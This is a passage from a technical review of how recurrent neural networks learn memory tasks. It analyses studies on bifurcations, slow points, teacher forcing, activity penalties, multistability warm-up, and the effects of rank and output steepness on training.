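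Kurtkaya and colleagues also estimated the longest delay that networks could learn at each learning rate. The critical learning rate scaled as the delay to the power −2.40 in the original task and −1.57 in the version with the extra period. Doubling the delay therefore lowered the critical learning rate by a factor of about 5.3 in the original task and 3.0 in the other version. The cycle model predicts an exponent between −2 and −3, which fits the original task but not the version with the extra period, even though cycles dominated in that version and the model should fit best there. Kurtkaya and colleagues treat their models as approximate bounds, since networks with more dimensions may find more efficient solutions.

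In a control experiment, 8,000 networks had to respond as soon as the cue appeared, for periods of varying length. The length hardly affected whether they could learn, which suggests that the difficulty comes from the delay rather than the duration of the trial.

The labels on the map are coarser than the labels for individual networks. An automatic rule labeled a successful network a limit cycle if its firing rates after the trial had a standard deviation of at least 0.1, and a ghost otherwise. A network that held the cue in a true attractor and then came to rest would therefore count as a ghost, and a chaotic network would count as a limit cycle. The map is good evidence that delay and learning rate affect whether the activity settles, but it does not show how many of the settled networks relied on slow points during the delay. The labels also cover only trained networks, so the map does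 not show the order of the stages during training.

### Task, initial weights or optimiser

The clearest evidence that the task influences the order comes from the two full-rank networks of Dinc and colleagues. Both started with random weights from the same distribution and learned by plain gradient descent with the same learning rate and noise level. One learned to discriminate before it learned to wait, and the other learned to wait before it learned to compare. But their delays also differed, and with only one network per task, the difference in order could be due to chance. The rank-two pair gives weaker evidence because the discrimination network used gradient descent without noise, while the match-to-sample network used Adam, an adaptive optimiser, with noise.

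Results from other designs also suggest that the order comes from the task. Proca and colleagues showed that in linear networks, modes with larger required strengths emerge earlier. All six networks that Torre and colleagues followed passed through the same stages, though their shared architecture may have imposed part of that order.

The initial weights seem to affect how many stages are visible and how long they last. One delayed-addition network jumped at epoch 120, long before the one with the intermediate stage, and Haputhanthri and colleagues suggest that it did so because it started close to a suitable landscape. Their evidence is the short search phase itself, so an independent measure of how close the network started would strengthen the explanation.

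The optimiser's settings affect when a network learns a strategy and which strategy it learns. Haputhanthri and colleagues found that smaller batches shortened the search phase, while changing the weight decay by orders of magnitude had little effect. With a delay of 75 ms, Kurtkaya and colleagues' rank-two networks formed limit cycles at moderate to high learning rates and slow points at the lowest ones.

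The order also depends on whether a network's output influences its later inputs, as it does in a closed-loop environment. Learning in a closed loop goes through different stages than learning in an open loop. Ger and Barak attribute the closed-loop stages to a competition between improving the immediate response and keeping the interaction with the environment stable over the long term. An order observed with prerecorded inputs may therefore not carry over to a network that controls something.

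Researchers could separate the effects of the optimiser and the initial weights by training many networks from the same initial weights with different optimisers, and many others from different initial weights with one optimiser, then analysing the landscape throughout each run. Existing studies either follow a few networks closely or classify thousands at the end of training.

### What the loss curve leaves out

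A loss curve can show that something changed, but often not what. The two drops in the cue-discrimination network's loss look similar, although new attractors appeared with one and new ghosts with the other. In the delayed-addition network, the change in loss at epoch 800 looked temporary, but the weights and slow points had changed permanently.

Splitting the loss according to the abilities that a task requires would make the curve more informative. In cue discrimination, the outputs for the two cues can be written as m + d and m − d. The squared error at each moment, averaged over the cues, is then

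m² + (d − s)²,

where s is 0 before the response period and 1 during it. The difference d measures discrimination, and its change between the delay and the response measures waiting. When the network answers too early, d is already positive during the delay. Once the ghosts have formed, d should stay near 0 until the response period.

Breaking down the training loss would not reliably reveal a change from slow points to a limit cycle, however, because the two can produce the same output throughout the trial. Running the network at each checkpoint for longer than the trial would expose the difference, as would adding a period after the response in test trials. That period should not be included in training, because Kurtkaya and colleagues' results show that it would change which strategy the network learns.

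## Whether changing the landscape changes learning

A bifurcation and a loss jump that occur at the same epoch may share a cause, such as an unusually large weight update. To find out whether the landscape affects learning, researchers have to change it and compare with otherwise identical training. Its effect is hard to isolate because an intervention that creates an attractor or slows the network's dynamics also changes the Jacobians, which usually changes the gradient.

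### Mixing in states from the data

Generalized teacher forcing is a training method for networks that learn to reproduce a recorded time series. At each step, it infers from the data what the network's state should be, z̄(t), and mixes this with the state z(t) that the network has computed:

z̃(t) = (1 − α) z(t) + α z̄(t).

The next update starts from z̃(t). With α = 0 the network runs freely, and with α = 1 the data replace its state at every step. Only a fraction 1 − α of the network's own state carries over, so every Jacobian in backpropagation is multiplied by 1 − α.

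Theorem 4 of Eisenmann and colleagues uses this shrinkage to rule out degenerate transcritical bifurcations, in which a fixed point or cycle moves off to infinity, and so to prevent the gradient from diverging there. For a PLRNN, let r = ‖A‖ + ‖W‖, which limits how much one update can stretch a displacement. If r is at most 1, any α strictly between 0 and 1 is enough. If r exceeds 1, α must lie between 1 − 1/r and 1. Under these conditions, the eigenvalues of a product of n Jacobians are at most [(1 − α)r]ⁿ in absolute value, which is below 1, whereas the bifurcation requires an eigenvalue of 1.

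The proof applies to the network while the data are forcing it. The piecewise-linear unit with slope a_R and bias h = 1 shows why this matters. Suppose the data hold the state at 2, which the free unit reproduces when a_R = 0.5. With α = 0.1, the forced unit settles at

z = (0.2a_R + 1) / (1 − 0.9a_R).

At a_R = 1, the free unit's fixed point has gone to infinity, but the forced unit rests at 12 and its sensitivity to a_R is 110. The error is large but finite, so gradient descent can bring a_R back down. If training ends with a_R above 1, the unit will diverge once the forcing stops.

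Eisenmann and colleagues demonstrated the method on a PLRNN with ten latent states that was learning a two-dimensional cycle. Without forcing, the loss jumped sharply several times at bifurcations, even though they clipped the gradient. With forcing at α = 0.1, the loss curve was smooth and much lower. They show one curve for each condition.

The theorem may not explain this example. An α of 0.1 meets the condition only if r is below 1.11, but the matrix norms of trained PLRNNs usually lie between 1 and 3. At r = 3, α would have to exceed 0.67. Forcing also keeps the state near the data, so errors have less time to build up. In addition, it multiplies the influence of a state 50 steps back by 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005. One could test the effect of gradient size by shrinking the Jacobians in the backward pass only and letting the state run freely. If the jumps disappeared, smaller gradients would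 be enough to explain the smooth curve.

The example supports the view that bifurcations disrupt learning. But the theorem covers only a type of bifurcation that no bounded time series requires. The method also needs data that specify the network's state. In a memory task, the target output during the delay is the same for every cue, so it doesn't specify which memory the network should hold.

### A penalty on fast activity

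Haputhanthri and colleagues took the opposite approach and tried to bring about the restructuring of slow points. The best predictor of this event that they found was the emergence of ramping neurons, whose activity rises or falls steadily during a trial. They therefore designated some units as memory neurons and penalised rapid changes in their states. This is temporal consistency regularisation:

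L = L_task + λ · (1/T) Σ_t Σ_i (x_i[t] − x_i[t−1])²,

where i runs over the memory neurons and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

The penalty is the squared speed of these neurons. It changes the weights, rather than the state as a fixed-point search does, so the states the network already visits become slow. It does not distinguish fixed points from slow points. It also directly favors ramps, because a rise of 1 in one step adds 1 to the sum, while the same rise spread over 40 equal steps adds only 0.025.

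Haputhanthri and colleagues applied the penalty to 20 of a PLRNN's 40 units on delayed addition. More networks left the search phase within 500 epochs than without it, and a stronger penalty shortened the phase. The slow points still restructured abruptly. In the example the paper shows, a second arm appeared.

A harder test used evidence accumulation, in which two input channels deliver random pulses and the network must report which delivered more. The networks had 50 tanh units and started with strong random connections, which are known to make training difficult. After 30,000 epochs, 14 of the 20 networks trained with the penalty had left the search phase, but none of the 20 trained without it had. A difference this large would rarely arise by chance. The main obstacle was the strong initial connections. Networks that started with weaker, standard weights learned the task without the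 penalty, and adding it made learning only slightly faster.

The penalty on speed could help in either of two ways even if no useful slow region formed. It directly discourages the chaotic activity that strong random connections can produce. It also supplies an error at every time step, which does not have to travel back through a long product of Jacobians.

Weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at each update, also helped more of these networks to leave the search phase, although it had made little difference in delayed addition. It substantially reduced the singular values of the recurrent matrix and left fewer of them above 1, so it probably helped by weakening the connections. Temporal consistency regularisation tended to preserve the largest singular values, so shrinking the weights is unlikely to explain its whole effect. Haputhanthri and colleagues leave open whether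 this regularisation removes the chaos. Measuring at successive epochs how fast nearby states separate would help answer this.

They also randomly disturbed the weights of a few networks just before the end of the search phase. This disturbance alone did not trigger the restructuring.

A further experiment showed that slowing the activity can create attractors. Haputhanthri and colleagues turned the penalty into a local learning rule,

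ΔW_ij = −λ (r_i[t] − r_i[t−Δt]) r_j[t−Δt],

where r denotes firing rates. The rule needs no target output. They presented 25 cues in turn and applied the rule for a short period after each one. Within as few as 12 rounds, the network had a stable fixed point for each cue. It reached that point after the cue ended and stayed there. This supports the claim that the penalty can change the attractor landscape, but with no task to learn, the experiment cannot show that the new attractors speed up learning.

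### A memory built in by hand

Haputhanthri and colleagues also gave networks a memory before training. For a subset of a PLRNN's units, they set the self-weight in A to 1 and the coupling weights W and bias h to 0. Without input, these units follow x[t] = x[t−1], so each can hold any value indefinitely. Together they form a manifold attractor, a continuous surface of fixed points. The attractor becomes approximate once training adjusts the weights.

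With this initialisation, the search phase in delayed addition disappeared. Only the built-in memory units carried both numbers throughout the trial, so the network did use this structure. Another version started with ordinary weights but used a penalty to pull some units towards the same settings during training, and restructuring then happened earlier.

These results are strong evidence that networks stay on the plateau because they lack a suitable memory. They do not show whether the networks lack the ability to hold a number or to carry a gradient, because the built-in units do both perfectly. If the self-weight were 0.9 instead of 1, about 1.5% of a stored number would remain after the 40 steps of a trial, and the gradient would shrink by the same factor.

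Researchers could separate the two effects with automatic differentiation software, using a self-weight of 1 in the forward pass and 0.9 in the backward pass, or the reverse. If the landscape matters by itself, a network with a self-weight of 1 only in the forward pass should learn faster than one with 0.9 in both passes. The existing result fits both the view that abilities require attractors and the view that slow regions are enough.

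### Adding attractors before training

In *Warming up recurrent neural networks to maximise reachable multistability greatly improves learning*, Lambrechts, De Geeter and colleagues (2021) used optimisation to give standard gated networks several attractors before training them on the task. To measure multistability, they took a set of states that the network reaches on real input sequences, let each state evolve under a constant input, and divided the number of different end points by the number of starting states. For 200 starting states, the value is 0.005 if they all reach one attractor and 1 if each reaches a different one.

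This count cannot guide gradient descent because it changes in jumps. Lambrechts and colleagues therefore replaced it with a smooth approximation v and minimised (v − 0.95)², averaged over the network's layers. After about 100 such updates, called the warm-up, ordinary training began. They tested LSTMs, GRUs and minimal gated units, a simplified type of GRU, on the following tasks:

| Task | What the network must do | Effect of warming up the whole network |
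|---|---|---|
| Copy first input | Reproduce the first of 50, 300 or 600 random numbers | Mean squared error below 0.001, compared with above 0.5 |
| Denoising | Reproduce five marked numbers from a sequence of 200 | Lower error |
| T-maze | Remember a cue along a corridor, then choose a turn | With a corridor of 200 steps, reaches the best policy sooner |
| Permuted MNIST, by pixel | Classify a handwritten digit from 784 shuffled pixels | No gain, and lower accuracy for LSTMs and GRUs |
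| Permuted MNIST, by line | Classify a digit from 28 shuffled lines and 72 blank ones | Lower accuracy |

The gain on the copy task is very large. The numbers have a variance of 1, so a network that always outputs 0 has an error of 1. A network that stores only the sign can reach an error of 1 − 2/π, or about 0.36. The ordinary networks did worse than this on average. By a standard approximation for rounding normally distributed numbers, an error of 0.001 requires about 50 distinct values. A single pitchfork bifurcation would not create that many attractors, which suggests that the warmed-up networks had either many attractors or a slow region that could hold a continuous range of values.

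The multistability measure cannot distinguish multiple fixed points from slow decay or a cycle. Lambrechts and colleagues let the states evolve for 2,000 steps and treated two end points as different if they were more than 10⁻⁴ apart. A linear unit that keeps 99.6% of its state at each step has only one attractor, but two states that start 1 apart are still about 3 × 10⁻⁴ apart after 2,000 steps, so the measure would count two attractors. It would also count different phases of a single cycle as separate attractors. The experiments therefore show that states which remain distinct for a long time help learning, but not that those states are fixed points.

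Lambrechts and colleagues also measured multistability during ordinary training. On the denoising task, the loss of GRUs and minimal gated units began to fall when their measured multistability began to rise. The warm-up supports a causal reading of this correlation, but it also changes the gates, the time constants and probably the size of the gradients.

Chrono initialisation sets an LSTM's gate biases so that it forgets slowly. On the copy task, a chrono-initialised LSTM performed well without a warm-up, particularly when its time constants matched the longest sequences. Its multistability rose as its loss fell, and adding a warm-up did not significantly improve the network. Long time constants may therefore account for part of the warm-up's benefit.

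The digit tasks instead require the network to combine many inputs. Lambrechts and colleagues suggest that for these tasks, how the state moves before it settles matters more than the number of attractors. They therefore split each layer in two and warmed up only one half. This design was among the best on all four supervised tasks. Its advantage was clear when 472 blank lines followed the image, so that the network had to process the digit and then remember the result. All these comparisons used three random seeds, so small differences between designs are uncertain.

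### Higher rank and softer outputs

Dinc and colleagues tested two ways to keep high learning rates from permanently stopping training. One was to raise the rank of the recurrent matrix. Higher-rank networks learned the delayed-activation task in fewer epochs. At a high learning rate, the few networks that avoided the no-learning zone had ranks of at least 10. The highest usable learning rate was almost a hundred times higher for full-rank networks than for rank-one networks.

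That last comparison changed the output as well as the rank. The rank-one networks had a fixed, steep output function of the latent variable κ, whereas the full-rank networks had a trainable readout of all 100 neurons. A separate comparison across nine ranks used the same kind of readout throughout, so it gives better evidence that rank itself matters.

Even there, rank affected the initial dynamics, as Dinc and colleagues acknowledge. Based on the variances of the initial weights, the eigenvalues of a rank-K matrix start within a circle of radius about √(K/100), which is 0.1 for rank 1, 0.32 for rank 10 and 1 for rank 100. In these networks, an activity pattern with eigenvalue λ decays at a rate of (1 − λ)/τ, where τ is the neurons' time constant. At rank 10, the slowest pattern lasts only about 1.5τ, but at rank 100 some patterns can last much longer. High-rank networks may therefore learn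 quickly both because they have more directions in which to change and because they start with slow activity. Scaling the initial weights to give every rank the same largest eigenvalue would help separate these explanations.

The other remedy was to make the output less confident. In the rank-one networks, the output is σ(c(κ − 1)), where σ is the logistic function and c sets its steepness. If a network is stuck at κ = −1 with c = 10, the slope of its output is about 2 × 10⁻⁸, so the error produces almost no gradient. With c = 1, the slope is 0.105, about five million times greater.

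Dinc and colleagues trained 100 rank-one networks with c = 10 for 6,000 epochs. Of these, 74 learned the task at some point, but 48 were stuck at the end, so at least 22 had learned it and then lost it. When the researchers lowered c and continued training, the stuck networks recovered. Lowering the confidence of full-rank networks on cue discrimination also raised their accuracy, in some cases to 100%, but setting it too low prevented lasting success.

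Of these experiments, this one most cleanly separates the effect of the landscape from that of the gradient. In the rank-one networks, the output does not feed back into the recurrent dynamics, so making the output less steep by lowering c leaves every fixed point and slow point where it was. Learning resumes because the error gradient reaches the weights again. If the network was stuck behind an unwanted attractor, further training can then remove that attractor through another bifurcation. The bifurcation that trapped the network was harmful partly because the steep output suppressed the gradient needed to reverse it.

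### Why avoiding and inducing bifurcations can both help

The effect of an intervention depends partly on what the network has already learned. An intervention can give the network a suitable landscape but interfere with fine-tuning once the network has one. With temporal consistency regularisation, stronger penalties shortened the search phase but often slowed learning after the restructuring. Haputhanthri and colleagues expect this regularisation to be harmful for tasks that require fast activity, such as generating a sine wave.

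Eisenmann and colleagues proved theorems about the harm that bifurcations cause, but they also tried to cause one deliberately. Their "look-ahead" procedure checks whether a step ten times as long as the current gradient step would take the network across a bifurcation away from a stable fixed point. In six training runs on neural recordings, they found signs that this could speed up convergence. They call it a proof of concept. Because the procedure also lengthens the step, a control should take equally long steps that cross no bifurcation.

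It also helps to separate the steep gradient at a bifurcation from the landscape on the other side. Generalized teacher forcing can reduce the first while still letting a network reach the second. Consider the tanh unit with b = 0, which must learn to hold +0.9 on some trials and −0.9 on others. With α = 0.1, its resting states on the positive trials are as follows:

| Weight w | Free unit | Forced unit |
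|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0 | 0.41 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.48 |
| 1.05 | 0.37 | 0.54 |

The free unit goes through a pitchfork bifurcation at w = 1, where its resting state changes infinitely steeply with w, but the forced unit's state changes smoothly as w passes 1. Training can therefore carry the weight past 1 without a steep gradient, and when the forcing stops, the unit has the two attractors it needs. A smooth loss curve under teacher forcing therefore doesn't rule out a bifurcation in the free network.

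The warm-up works in a similar way. To avoid gradient problems, Lambrechts and colleagues at first let the states evolve for only a few steps, then raised the limit by ten steps per update, up to 200. The network can also acquire its attractors before it has any task performance to lose.
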